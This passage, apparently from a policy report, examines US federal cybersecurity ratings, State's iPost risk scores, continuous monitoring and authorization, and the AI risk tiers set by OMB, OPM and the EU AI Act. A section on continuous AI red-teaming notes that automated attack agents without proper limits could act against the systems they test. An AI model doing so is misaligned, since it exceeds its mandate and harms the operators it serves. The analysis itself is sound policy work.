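Looking only at serious breaches avoids some of these problems but leaves very few cases. Civilian agencies had three major incidents in fiscal 2022, at Agriculture, Education and the Treasury's Internal Revenue Service. Of the three departments, only Education was rated effective that year. One in three is close to the share of large agencies rated effective, which is about what we would expect if the ratings made no difference, but three incidents are too few to tell. The Education breach also happened through a loan website run by a vendor, and a department-wide rating is weak evidence of how secure any one website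 is.

CIGIE ran a logistic regression on the 2020 to 2022 data to test whether the scores for the five functions predicted the overall verdict. A strong result would show that inspectors general were consistent with their own scores, not that agencies with good scores suffered fewer breaches.

Test attacks provide better evidence that particular controls matter. When the State Department had people try to break into its systems, 80 percent of the successful attacks used vulnerabilities already in NIST's public database. Wilshusen said GAO's audits often found known flaws that agencies had not fixed, and that outside reports had traced many real attacks to flaws that already had a patch available, sometimes for six months or more. Prompt patching would probably have prevented many of these attacks, so an agency that actually patched promptly, as required, would be safer. It is much less clear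 that a higher overall score makes an agency safer, because the score also reflects many other things, such as how well the agency documents its policies.

A fairer test would be to send the same red team against similar agencies with high and low ratings and compare how often it got in. Agencies have the means to do some of this, but in fiscal 2022 only 13 of the 23 agencies had a red team, and 318 of their 6,218 systems (5 percent) went through a red team exercise.

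### What the requirements achieved

Part of the case for the law is how little existed before it. Davis said that when Congress passed the 2002 act, the government had no coordinated effort against cyberattacks, and agencies "needed to walk before they could run". Agencies can't protect systems they don't know they have, and in 2003 fewer than half of the large agencies could produce an inventory that both they and their inspectors general considered complete. By June 2004, all 24 reported having one and keeping it up to date.

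The law also gave security staff a minimum standard and the authority to insist on it. In interviews for GAO's 2022 review, officials at all 24 large agencies said the law had made their security programs more effective, 14 of them to a great extent and 10 to a moderate extent. Officials at the General Services Administration said that before the law, many groups had competed to define good practice. One at the Social Security Administration said the requirements made it easier to persuade management to do more about security.

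These officials have a stake in the law, which supports their authority and budgets, but they also criticized it freely, which makes their praise more believable. Officials at six agencies complained that the yearly reviews focused too much on compliance. The Social Security official said that if one employee had not completed security training, the agency would fail that requirement and have to spend resources on it that might have gone to a greater risk. An Education official said the department received its audit findings in October or November and wrote a plan to fix the problems in December, before the next audit began in February.

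As at OPM, naming an official responsible for security made little difference when neglect had no consequences. OMB complained in early 2004 that officials did not understand their security duties, so nobody could properly hold them accountable. Two decades later, inspectors general at 21 of the 24 large agencies told GAO that poor management accountability contributed to ineffective security programs.

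Some inspectors general defended compliance reviews as the right tool for agencies whose programs are still immature. This seems right for an agency that has no inventory or has never tested its backups, because almost any honestly completed checklist would expose those gaps. The Social Security official said that stronger programs get less and less out of the same checklist as they improve. OMB moved partway toward this view in December 2021, when it told inspectors general to consider the practical effect of a weak control, not only whether the control was present.

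## Continuous monitoring and the control of changes

An official authorizes a system as it stands on a particular day, but engineers keep changing it. The State Department once compared two full scans of its network taken 15 days apart and found 150 to 200 significant software changes a week. It told GAO that this came to 24,000 changes over three years, the usual gap between its written security reports. Continuous monitoring checks whether a system's controls still work despite such changes.

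### Choosing what to measure

NIST's guide to continuous monitoring is SP 800-137. GAO's *Information Security* (2011), an audit of the State Department's monitoring, lists the steps in the guide's December 2010 draft. An agency writes a strategy, chooses its measures, decides how often to take them, and collects the data. It then analyzes and reports the results, responds to them, and revises the strategy as it learns. It can respond by fixing the problem, accepting the risk, transferring it, or avoiding it. Turning off the feature that causes a risk is one way to avoid it.

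NIST uses "continuous" to mean often enough to support decisions about risk, not constantly. An agency might therefore look for software flaws every day and inspect a building's locks once a year. Controls that are likely to change should get priority.

The disability benefits agency's assessor found that departed employees' accounts stayed open for weeks. To monitor this, the agency could count each night how many accounts were still open more than a day after their owners left. Any such account would trigger an alert to an administrator, and if it stayed open for a week, the deputy commissioner who accepted the risk would be notified. Without rules like these, the agency could collect accurate figures every night and nobody would have to act on them.

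Frequent checks matter because a new weakness stays hidden until the next check. If weaknesses appear at random times, they stay hidden for an average of half the interval between checks. That is 18 months for a review every three years, six months for a yearly test and three and a half days for a weekly scan. The system stays exposed even longer, because somebody still has to fix the weakness once it is found.

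### How iPost scored a computer

State built its own monitoring application, iPost, before detailed federal guidance existed. iPost converted results from scanning and management tools into points, with more points meaning more risk. The table gives the scoring rules as of August 2010 and the average points per computer at one site, from a sample report that GAO reproduced.

| Component | Points for each computer | Sample site |
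|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | Up to 10 for each flaw | 3.3 |
| Missing patches | 3, 6, 9 or 10 each, by risk | 0.0 |
| Unsafe settings | Up to 0.9 each | 7.9 |
| Old antivirus data | 6 a day after a 6-day grace period | 1.4 |
| Standard software | 5 for each missing or unapproved version | 3.9 |
| Old user passwords | 1 for each day past 60 days | 0.2 |
| Old computer passwords | 1 for each day past 35 days | 0.0 |
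| Management tool not reporting | 100, plus 10 a day | 0.9 |
| Missed flaw scans | 5 after 15 days, plus 1 a week | 3.0 |
| Missed settings scans | 5 after 30 days, plus 1 every 15 days | 4.2 |

Software flaws already had standard severity scores from 0 to 10 in a public database. The State Department cubed each score and divided by 100, because adding the original scores would have made two flaws rated 4 equal to one rated 8, which it considered far more dangerous. An 8 became 5.12 points and a 4 became 0.64, so it took eight 4s to equal one 8.

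A computer might have one flaw rated 8, one rated 4, a missing critical patch, one unapproved program, and antivirus data two days past the grace period. Its score would be 5.12 + 0.64 + 10 + 5 + 12 = 32.76. The late antivirus updates add more to the score than the missing critical patch, which might be right but needs a justification.

iPost scored a site by dividing the total points of the site's computers by the number of computers. The sample site had 14,151.6 points and a score of 24.3, so it must have had about 582 computers (14,151.6 / 24.3). The ten averages in the table should also add up to 24.3, but they add up to 24.8, and rounding cannot quite explain the difference.

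About a third of the site's points came from the last three rows, which penalize missing data rather than known weaknesses. If every computer that had missed its flaw scans had just reached the 5-point penalty, an average of 3.0 would mean that 60 percent of the site's computers had gone at least 15 days without a scan. If those computers had instead gone five weeks longer, each would have received 10 points, and the same average would mean that 30 percent had missed their scans.

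Unsafe settings were the largest component, but State's documents gave inconsistent figures, from 0.8 to 4.31, for the most points a single wrong setting could receive.

### Letter grades for embassies

State converted each site's score into a letter grade from A+ to F-. At first a site could earn an A+ with as many as 40 points per computer, the equivalent of four flaws of the worst kind on every machine. State conceded that this was "hardly laudable", but it wanted managers to see that they could succeed. By late 2009 a disproportionate share of sites had As and Bs, so State began to make each grade three times harder to earn. The sample site, with 24.3 points, would have earned an A+ on the first scale, but not if the cutoff fell to a third of 40, or about 13.

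The grades worked only if managers thought they were fair. In early 2009, some embassies' grades had stalled because a program from headquarters relied on an outdated version of Java, which embassy staff could not update. That March, State moved the points to the headquarters executive responsible for the software, who could fix the problem.

Sites graded C- or worse for three months in a row were supposed to get a warning letter. Between April 2009 and March 2010, 62 of 483 sites got one, and GAO found six more that should have received letters.

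GAO also surveyed iPost's users, though the 40 who replied were not a representative sample. Of those, 31 looked at iPost at least once a week, and more than half said the points helped them decide what to fix first. One official told GAO that the grades helped in deciding whether to fix flaws (if the grade was below an A) or work on something else. A good grade could therefore lead someone to stop fixing flaws, so it was important to know what the grade left out.

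### What an 89 percent fall in risk meant

State reported that measured risk fell by 89 percent in the year to July 2009, and that the total reduction had reached 93 percent by July 2010. GAO's July 2011 audit explains how much depends on the word "measured":

- iPost covered only Windows computers. It left out about 5,000 routers and switches, as well as firewalls, databases and mainframes.
- Its ten components were ones that State's existing tools could already check. They did not include physical protection, contingency planning or personnel security.
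- State could not show how far the points reflected the threats it faced, the likelihood of an attack or the harm one would do. It had not adjusted the standard severity scores to suit its own network.

Because of the third gap, iPost's points had little connection to impact levels. As far as the published rules show, a flaw rated 8 received 5.12 points whether it was on a server holding visa records or on a receptionist's computer.

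If the risk that iPost measured fell by 89 percent and the rest stayed the same, the fall in State's total risk depended on the share iPost measured, which nobody knew. Total risk would have fallen by about 45 percent if that share was half, but only 18 percent if it was a fifth. The reduction would have been smaller still if attackers who found Windows computers harder to break into had turned to the routers.

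A site's score could also fall without any repairs. GAO noted that State sometimes curved scores, moved points to another office, or changed which office was responsible for a group of computers. Moving points between offices should not change the department's total as long as State kept counting them, so transfers alone are unlikely to explain an 89 percent fall.

Missing data could also lower a score. When a computer missed its scans for long enough, iPost deleted its old results and added points for not reporting instead. A computer with 30 points of software flaws might therefore drop to about 5 points. The penalty grew by one point a week, so the score would take 25 weeks to return to 30. There is no evidence that anyone avoided scans to improve a grade, but scans often missed computers anyway. GAO checked 120 weekly scans at 15 sites in the summer of 2010. Only 7 percent reached every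 Windows computer at the site, and 28 percent reached fewer than 40 percent of them.

Different iPost reports gave totals for the network ranging from about 84,000 to 121,000 computers. Because the scores are averages, dividing the same number of points by the higher total gives a score 31 percent lower than the lower one would.

Much of the improvement was probably real. GAO credited iPost with helping staff find and fix flaws faster, because they got new information within days or weeks instead of every three years. But 89 percent is a poor estimate of how much safer the department became.

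### State's reply

State rejected three of GAO's seven recommendations and accepted two others only in part. It argued that monitoring everything would be "impossible and impracticable", and that agencies need only adequate security. GAO answered that it had asked State only to recognize that the score gave an incomplete view of risk, not to monitor everything. GAO seems right, since a partial score can be very useful as long as nobody treats it as a complete measure of risk.

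The State Department had a better answer to the criticism that its points ignored threats, because it could override the points. After the "Operation Aurora" attack on Google became public in January 2010, the department set aside its usual scale and created a special designation for the threat, to get an Internet Explorer patch onto 94,200 workstations without delay.

State and GAO also disagreed about paperwork. State saw little value in more documents about a network that changed every week, but it had excused some weaknesses for a year or more without writing a plan to fix them. GAO pointed out that monitoring does not replace an authorizing official's decision to accept a risk. If nobody adds the excused weaknesses to the authorization documents, the official may not know about the risks they pose.

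State also refused to list in iPost who was responsible for security at each site. When GAO asked for those names, some of the answers were wrong. The Army was testing a similar approach and had learned that it needed to identify who was responsible for each noncompliant device, according to Nextgov's *GAO raps State's computer security monitoring program*.

State's early lead did not last. An accounting firm's audit for the State Department OIG, *Audit of the Department of State Information Security Program* (2015), found that the department had not properly implemented continuous monitoring. Federal Times (2015) reported that the auditors mainly blamed the way State was organized. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2023) found that State had a documented risk management program but had not fully implemented it.

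### Tools for the whole government

The Department of Homeland Security set up the Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation program in 2012 to give civilian agencies monitoring tools. The tools identify the hardware and software on a network and compare them with what the agency expects to find.

The program also has its own score, AWARE, which CISA (2023) developed partly from iPost and partly from a Justice Department dashboard. AWARE accounts for a defect's type, its age and whether it is on a high-value system. The last factor addresses part of GAO's criticism of iPost, because the same defect can count for more on a high-value system.

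Agencies were slow to adopt the tools. An early GAO review found that most of the 23 selected agencies had not fully implemented the program's first two phases. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2020) then examined how the FAA, the Indian Health Service and the Small Business Administration used the tools. All three agencies' hardware inventories had missing information and duplicates. At one agency, the tools gave about 40 percent of the hardware at least two identifiers.

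Duplicate records can make a security measure look better or worse than it is. Suppose an agency has 1,000 devices, of which 100 have a serious flaw, and its tools count 400 of the devices twice, so the inventory lists 1,400. If none of the flawed devices are duplicated, the share with the flaw appears to be 7 percent instead of 10. If all of them are, it appears to be 14 percent.

The program aims to reduce agencies' exposure to known flaws and unsafe settings, improve their response to attacks, give a clearer view of security across the government, and simplify FISMA reporting. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) found that it had met two of these four goals. A summary by GovWhitePapers suggests that it had not fully met the last two.

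A technician can fix a flaw on a computer even if the tools list that computer twice, but adding up the lists from 23 agencies gives a misleading total. Thirteen years after the program began, GAO recommended, among other things, that the department fix the quality of the data, and the department agreed.

### Authorizing the process instead of the system

With good monitoring, an official can also authorize the process a team uses to build, test and release software, rather than a single version of the software. Carroll reports that Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, set up this kind of authorization, called continuous authorization, in 2018. Its developers could then release tested updates without seeking a new authorization for each one.

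When a team's software automatically blocks any update that fails a security test, the official's job becomes judging whether the tests are good and whether developers can get around them. This uses the official's time efficiently, but a gap in the tests can let the same kind of mistake through in every later update.

In 2024, the Defense Department set entry conditions for all its programs. A program must monitor its controls continuously, actively defend its system against attacks, and follow "DevSecOps" practices, which means building security into software development and releasing changes in small batches.

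These conditions do not make a first authorization easier to get. Carroll notes that nearly every claim of an "ATO in a day" comes from a program that had already built its automated tools and a relationship with its authorizing official. Comparing those programs with newcomers would therefore exaggerate what continuous authorization achieves. New applications can save work by running on a platform that the government has already authorized. If a team designs its application for that platform, the platform can supply more than 80 percent of the required controls, which would leave the team fewer than 60 to handle out of 300.

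In 2025 Katie Arrington, then the department's acting chief information officer, said she was "blowing up the RMF, blowing up the ATOs." That September the department announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which is supposed to move programs from static checklists to automation and continuous monitoring. Its ten principles also include training, reciprocity and a focus on the most critical controls. Carroll expects the construct to help cloud applications most, especially those that fit existing platforms. Its benefit to systems like drone swarms, which operate partly outside the cloud, is less clear.

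FedRAMP is attempting something similar for unclassified cloud services through FedRAMP 20x. It wants providers to supply security information that software can read and check automatically. For example, a provider might report every day how many administrators can log in with only a password, instead of promising in writing that none can. FedRAMP is also pursuing AI-assisted assessment.

By late 2026 there was little evidence of how well these newer programs worked. In August, Carroll considered it too early to judge the military's new construct. Its effect on speed will be hard to measure without a baseline for the old process. FedRAMP's faster approvals don't show whether automated checks catch more weaknesses than human reviewers did. Someone could test this by planting known weaknesses in test systems and comparing how many each method finds, and how quickly.

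### Which changes are significant?

Military programs must document any significant change to an authorized system and may have to submit it to the authorizing official for review. Carroll notes that nobody has precisely defined "significant". The official has the final say, but the program manager, who most wants to release updates, usually has to decide first whether to submit a change.

In Carroll's drone scenario, the system needs new features, patches and design changes soon after its authorization, but the official's staff have no time for another assessment. The manager can release the updates and ask for forgiveness later, or hold them for months while people in the field use software without the fixes they need. The rule is vague enough that the manager could defend either choice.

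Whether to wait for a review before releasing a fix depends partly on how long the review takes. Let L be the expected monthly loss from leaving the old software in place, t the review's length in months, and R the expected loss the review would prevent by catching mistakes in the update. Waiting is worthwhile if R > L × t. Suppose an unfixed flaw costs $20,000 a month in expected losses and a review would prevent $30,000 in losses. If the review takes one month, the manager should wait. If it takes four months, waiting costs $80,000, so the manager should release the fix. It can therefore be sensible for a slow office to skip reviews that would be worthwhile in a faster one.

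In practice, neither person has much reason to do this calculation honestly, since the manager answers for delays and the official for breaches.

Officials also cannot solve the problem by asking to see every change. Even if only 1 percent of State's 24,000 changes had needed an official's review, there would have been 240 reviews in three years, or more than one a week for a single network. A narrow definition of significant change would reduce the number of reviews but let more changes through without one. Many small changes can also add up to a very different system, even if none would count as significant alone.

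Agencies could remove some of the guesswork by deciding in advance how to handle each kind of change. The benefits agency might require a review before anyone adds a new type of information or a new way for outsiders to connect, such as the phone app that lets claimants change their bank details. It could let engineers install tested security patches immediately and report most other changes afterwards. These rules would be easier to audit than a judgment about whether a change is significant, though some changes would not fit any category.

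An organization may fail to reassess a changed system even when the rules clearly require it. VA's policy required it to reassess its patient complaints system after moving it to the cloud, but it did not. A team may also not know about a change. In the drone scenario, the program relies on cloud services and copies their assessment reports into its authorization package by hand, so the copy doesn't change when someone reassesses a service.

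### Why monitoring remains weak

Continuous monitoring became a formal requirement in 2014. More than a decade later, Carroll calls it one of the least consistently executed parts of the framework. Carroll bases this judgment on documents and practitioners' accounts rather than a count of programs, but it fits what auditors found at the State Department.

Much of continuous monitoring is still manual, and the officials' few staff must also handle new authorizations. Programs need dedicated auditors and automated tools, but many did not plan for them at the start. Officials therefore fall back on fixed-term authorizations and review a system again only when its authorization expires.

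The teams that watch for attacks often ask for administrator rights to applications they do not fully understand. With those rights, the teams could respond to an intruder much faster, but they could also accidentally cause the kind of outage they are there to prevent. Both concerns are reasonable, and an agency should decide before an attack whether to grant the rights.

### Continuous attacks by AI

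Carroll proposes to replace much of this work with automated attacks. Once a system meets the most critical controls, its managers would stop treating the remaining controls as a checklist. Instead, AI agents would try to break into the system throughout its life, starting during development, without warning the people who run it. People with the skills to do this are too scarce to test every system.

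The main advantage is that a successful attack is direct evidence of a weakness that matters, whereas iPost's points depended on someone's judgment of what mattered. Attack results could also help a team decide which flaws to fix first.

Carroll acknowledges that the agents may be wrong, that people may trust them too readily or stop thinking for themselves, and that without proper limits the agents could even act against the systems they are supposed to test. Carroll replies that today's assessors already rely on checklists for technology they do not understand. This is a fair criticism of the present system, but it does not show that AI agents would do better, and the proposal includes no trial results.

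Automated attacks would also miss some problems that a checklist catches, such as staff being unable to restore the system from backups after a fire. A large number of findings will not help if the team has no time to fix them.

Carroll suggests paying for the agents with either a fixed percentage of each program's budget or a separate estimate for each program. At 1 percent, a $200 million program would have $2 million for testing and a $2 million program would have $20,000, even if the smaller program held more dangerous information. Separate estimates would avoid this problem but give managers more room to ask for too little.

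Carroll would also experiment with agents that share security assessments between agencies. If someone found a new flaw in a cloud service, these agents would alert every system that uses the service, and each system's AI red team would check whether the flaw endangered that system. The teams would no longer depend on old copies of assessment reports. But the agents would need access to information about weaknesses across the government, which would make them a very valuable target for spies.

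For this reason, Carroll would permanently exclude nuclear command systems and start with unclassified, low-impact ones. This is a sensible way to limit the damage from a mistake, but only if the impact levels are right. For example, VA's patient complaints system has a doubtful low rating, which could have made it one of the first systems included in the experiment.

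## How AI systems are sorted into risk tiers today

Four schemes now sort AI systems by risk, and a single product can fall under all of them. A US agency that uses an AI tool must assign an impact level to the surrounding information system and decide whether the tool counts as "high-impact AI", a category OMB created in 2025. A company that sells the tool in Europe must classify it under the EU AI Act. The developer of the tool's underlying model may also test the model against its own capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which the developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards.

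Some regulators have added tiers for their own industries. For example, the OCC (2026), the federal supervisor of national banks, has published illustrative tiers for the AI that banks use.

### An impact level plus controls for AI

Under FIPS 199, teams rate AI systems the same way as other systems, by how much harm a security failure could cause. In a guide to tailoring security controls for AI, DoD (2025) says the rating depends on what the system does for the mission, how much losing it would harm the mission, and what information passes through it.

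That information includes the model's training data and its outputs. Integrity matters a great deal because an attacker who alters the training data can affect every later decision. DoD warns that poor protection could lead a model to make misinformed choices or give biased results. Availability also matters when soldiers need an answer in time to act.

Teams choose which of the guide's suggested controls are appropriate and feasible, and the guide does not apply to systems already in operation. Every AI system still needs an authorization.

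NIST is writing "overlays", which adapt a baseline to a particular kind of system. Its staff match known attacks on AI to controls in SP 800-53, note which of those controls the moderate baseline already includes, and tailor the controls to typical uses. The outline NIST (2026) published in January contains 11 sample controls and proposes 48 more. One control, "least privilege", limits people to the access they need. The overlay would extend it to the model and to the automated processes that feed it data.

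The outline covers two uses of predictive AI. One forecasts when equipment will need maintenance. The other scans résumés, predicts which candidates will succeed and automates the initial screening. NIST assumes both run on moderate-impact systems that already have the moderate baseline in place.

Assuming an impact level gives NIST's staff a fixed starting point, and they have asked for alternatives and plan to revisit the assumption. But an overlay that assumes a level can't help a team choose one. It also fits low-impact and high-impact systems badly, because a low-impact system may lack many of the controls the overlay assumes and a high-impact system needs others that it leaves out.

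The overlays are also behind schedule. NIST first aimed to publish a draft for comment in early fiscal 2026, then moved the target to the third quarter, which ended in June. In October 2026, the newest text on the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025), was still the January outline. The page uses "Super Intelligence" because a September 2026 executive order told agencies to write that instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST plans five volumes, including one on AI agents, and hopes to finish them in 2027 if it has the resources. Organizations will be able to use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

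NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the preliminary draft of the Cyber AI Profile, is broader. It organizes advice by the results an organization wants, and covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defense and resisting attacks that use AI. The profile would cover a power grid that uses AI to balance loads, for example, according to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*. NIST held three working sessions on the profile in April and May 2026. It was still reviewing comments on the preliminary draft after the autumn change of name, according to its project page, *Cyber SI Profile*.

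All of this guidance concerns security, so an agency could follow it perfectly and still run an AI system that often gives wrong answers, even if nobody has tampered with it. The Defense Department's guide explicitly leaves performance expectations to other documents.

### The case for borrowing from cybersecurity

Schoemaker (2024) argued in *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* that the government should enforce AI standards through its contracts, as it does with security standards. The government awards more than $760 billion in contracts a year. Companies that want these contracts have to meet its security rules, and they often apply the same practices to their commercial business. Schoemaker recommended sorting AI systems into several risk categories, with stricter requirements and checks for the riskier ones.

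The Defense Department's experience shows why the checks matter. It first let suppliers vouch for their own security, but a 2019 audit of nine contractors found that they did not meet many of the required controls, including some of the most basic. The department then proposed on-site inspections before it awarded any contract. After suppliers and agencies objected, a revised plan cut the number of suppliers that would need an outside audit from 221,286 to 78,085.

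The department estimated that a self-assessment costs a company about $14,300 a year and an outside assessment about $37,000. The smaller program therefore saves suppliers roughly $3.3 billion a year (143,201 × $22,700). These savings are a strong argument for reserving audits for risky systems. However, each supplier also saves $22,700 a year by getting into the lower category, so someone has to check the categories as well.

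Schoemaker thought OMB's categories at the time, "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI, were too coarse because they imposed the same minimum practices on a robot arm that sorts goods and on AI that guides a missile. The missile example no longer fits, because OMB's current policy does not cover AI in national security systems. But the same problem can arise in civilian agencies, where one tool might delay a payment by a day and another might stop it entirely.

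Congress has since taken up part of the idea in the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act, which orders a security framework for AI that the Pentagon buys, according to Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*.

### OMB's high-impact category

OMB replaced its two categories with a single one in April 2025, in OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), also known as M-25-21. A use of AI is high-impact if it meets two conditions:

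- The AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action.
- That decision or action has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights and privacy, access to jobs, housing, credit and government services, health and safety, critical infrastructure, and valuable or sensitive government assets.

Unlike FIPS 199, M-25-21 bases a system's tier partly on how heavily an office relies on the system's output, so two offices can use identical software on identical data and reach different tiers.

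The memo also applies to the AI function, not to the whole information system around it. Under the high-water mark, one high-impact feature would make an entire benefits system high-impact, but under the memo only that feature is. This avoids a lot of unnecessary work, but agencies have to decide what counts as one function. If an agency considers a tool's summaries and its recommendations separately, each may look less important than the two together.

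OMB presumes that some uses of AI are high-impact, including those related to applications for federal services, biometric identification, the movement of robots and federal employment decisions. An agency can overcome the presumption if an official documents why the use does not meet the definition of high-impact and notifies the agency's chief AI officer.

Agencies must follow minimum practices for high-impact uses of AI, according to National Law Review. They must test the AI before deployment, assess its impact before and during use, train the people who oversee it, and give those affected a remedy or an appeal. They must stop or pause any use that does not comply. OMB gave agencies 365 days, until April 2026, to document their compliance, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*.

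The chief AI officer can waive one or more of these practices, usually on the grounds that a practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights or would unacceptably impede critical operations. Agencies must report waivers to OMB and disclose them publicly. But an agency that wants to avoid the work gains more by deciding that a use is not high-impact, since that removes all the minimum practices at once.

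The chief AI officer has different incentives from an authorizing official. OMB expects chief AI officers to promote AI adoption, but also to oversee compliance, track which uses are high-impact, and set up an independent review before anyone accepts the risk. An officer whose superiors care mostly about adoption will tend to accept low classifications, while an authorizing official tends to ask for more controls.

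### How agencies have classified their AI

In 2024, under the old categories, agencies reported that about 16 percent of their AI uses affected rights or safety, according to FedScoop. The Department of Health and Human Services reported more AI uses than any other agency but put only four of them in those categories. In its next inventory, it listed none of the four as high-impact.

HHS may have been right, because most AI in a large department could be used for tasks like searching documents or drafting emails. But the pattern resembles the FAA's long failure to rate any system high. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that agencies have often reasoned that an AI tool isn't high-impact if it doesn't directly make a decision.

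Outsiders can't easily check that reasoning. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify certain uses of commercial products on a form instead of reporting each one, because there are too many to list, but agencies must still report high-impact uses individually. If an agency wrongly decides that one of these commercial uses is not high-impact, it may never appear as a separate entry that someone could question.

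The Federation of American Scientists (2026) describes the current policy as more flexible and agency-driven than its predecessor. The Federation had earlier found that agencies and vendors struggled to work out when during a purchase to assess risk. Flexibility could help with that, but it also makes agencies' inventories harder to compare.

### AI that evaluates job applicants

The most detailed interpretation of "principal basis" comes from OPM. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, OPM's director, Kupor (2026), told agencies that most common uses of AI in hiring are generally not high-impact, even though OMB presumes that AI used for hiring decisions is. OPM consulted OMB on the memo, but the memo's assessments are not official OMB determinations.

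The memo's test is what actually justifies the decision. If an official independently reviews the evidence, the official's own judgment supplies the justification and the AI's output does not. If the official merely approves what the AI produced, the output is a principal basis even though a human signed. The memo applies this to several uses:

| Use of AI | Generally not high-impact if | High-impact if |
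|---|---|---|
| Drafting job announcements | An official reviews and revises the draft | The official adopts it without substantive, documented review |
| Screening résumés | An official decides from the underlying documents | Officials approve the output without reviewing the documents |
| Scoring and ranking candidates | An official can trace each score to the agreed criteria and the applicant's answers | Nobody can trace or review how the AI reached the score |
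| Checking a file before a job offer | The AI only flags administrative problems for a person to verify | The output influences a candidate's ranking or eligibility |

OPM has good reasons for writing this down. OPM's *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* calls some agencies overly cautious for assuming that any use of AI in hiring was high-impact. Federal hiring takes 87 days on average, and the administration wants to reduce that to 80. A footnote in OMB's M-25-21 also supports the interpretation, since it allows for AI in high-impact areas that doesn't meet the high-impact definition because its output isn't a principal basis for the decision.

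For uses that are not high-impact, the memo still requires agencies to apply veterans' preference correctly, accommodate applicants with disabilities, keep records that auditors can check, and let rejected applicants ask for reconsideration. Agencies that use AI to screen résumés must also do enough sampling and quality assurance to justify relying on it.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told FedScoop that the guidance is generally a positive step because it gives agencies clear instructions. But Anex-Ries worries that a tool can strongly affect an outcome without being classified as high-impact. Summaries and recommendations about a job candidate are likely to influence who gets hired, yet an agency could use them without following the minimum practices. Both Anex-Ries and OPM point out that a high-impact label does not prohibit a use.

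The memo's conditions are strict as written but hard to reconcile with saving time. Suppose a job attracts 1,000 applicants and an official needs 15 minutes to read each file, or 250 hours in total. If AI summaries cut that to 3 minutes each, the total falls to 50 hours. Some of the 200 hours saved may come from finding the evidence faster, because the summaries cite the documents. But the memo calls for officials to review the whole package, and the more time a tool saves, the less plausible it is that they did.

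Suppose also that 400 of the applicants are qualified and the AI wrongly recommends rejecting 20 of them. Officials who read the files closely might catch 18 of these mistakes, while officials who skim might catch 4 and wrongly reject the other 16 applicants. The paperwork could look the same in both cases, since each file would contain an official's recorded conclusion.

An agency could tell the difference by having someone evaluate a random sample of rejected applicants without seeing the AI's output. That is much like the testing and monitoring required for high-impact AI, so to show that it is exempt from the minimum practices, an agency needs some of the evidence those practices would produce. OPM's sampling condition partly addresses this, but the agency that wants to use the tool decides how much sampling is enough. OPM says it will address AI in its oversight of agencies' hiring,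 which could provide an outside check.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, binds companies as well as public bodies. It has four levels of risk, which Schoemaker lists as unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. An AI system's level depends mainly on its intended purpose.

The EU AI Act bans systems that pose an unacceptable risk, such as those that score people's social behavior and lead to unjustified treatment. High-risk systems include safety components of certain products and AI for uses listed in an annex, such as hiring, credit scoring, school admissions and public authorities' decisions about who is eligible for essential benefits.

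The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, must manage the system's risks throughout its life. The provider must also check the quality of the training data, keep technical documentation, and design the system so that people can oversee it. For most listed uses, including benefits, the provider assesses its own compliance. The bans and the duties for general-purpose models began to apply in 2025, before most high-risk duties.

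Article 6(3) lets a provider conclude that a system for a listed use is not high-risk after all, because it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. At least one of four conditions must hold:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type.
- It improves the result of something a person has already done, such as the wording of a finished letter.
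- It looks for patterns or deviations in earlier decisions, and does not replace or influence a person's assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating documents.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things like a person's health, finances or behavior.

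Providers must document their reasoning for a system's classification before they put it on the market. Authorities can ask to see this documentation, overrule the classification, and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act and OMB's "principal basis" test both exempt AI that plays a minor part in a decision. In Europe, the provider decides whether the exemption applies, usually before any customer has used the system. In the United States, the agency decides for its own use. The provider understands the software better but can't know whether a hurried caseworker will read the case file. The agency can find that out, but its judgment may be biased because it wants the efficiency it expects from the tool. The EU denies the exemption to systems that profile people, even if a human reviews their output, which makes this rule harder to game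 than either test.

In *CORTEX*, Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025) object that the Act's broad categories don't allow finer distinctions. They propose a composite score that multiplies likelihood by impact and adjusts the result for factors such as the setting and the system's technical exposure. The score uses 29 groups of vulnerabilities, which they derived from more than 1,200 recorded AI incidents. Such a score could help an organization decide which of ten high-risk systems to fix first. But a law still has to set a cutoff, and each adjustment is another judgment that people can dispute, as with the State Department's iPost points.

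For general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, the Act uses training compute. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic steps of arithmetic. A common estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens uses about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens it would use about 1.02 × 10^25, just over it, though the two models would probably be almost equally capable.

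The provider of a model above the threshold must notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous behavior, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attackers. The provider can argue that its model does not pose systemic risks. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risks.

Compute is a useful measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins, but it only approximates what a model can do. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) deliberately defines the most advanced AI by its capabilities, without a compute threshold, and notes that the boundary also depends on the tools and permissions people give it. A model that can send money is more dangerous than the same model limited to a chat window, even though its training compute is the same.

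### Developers' capability thresholds

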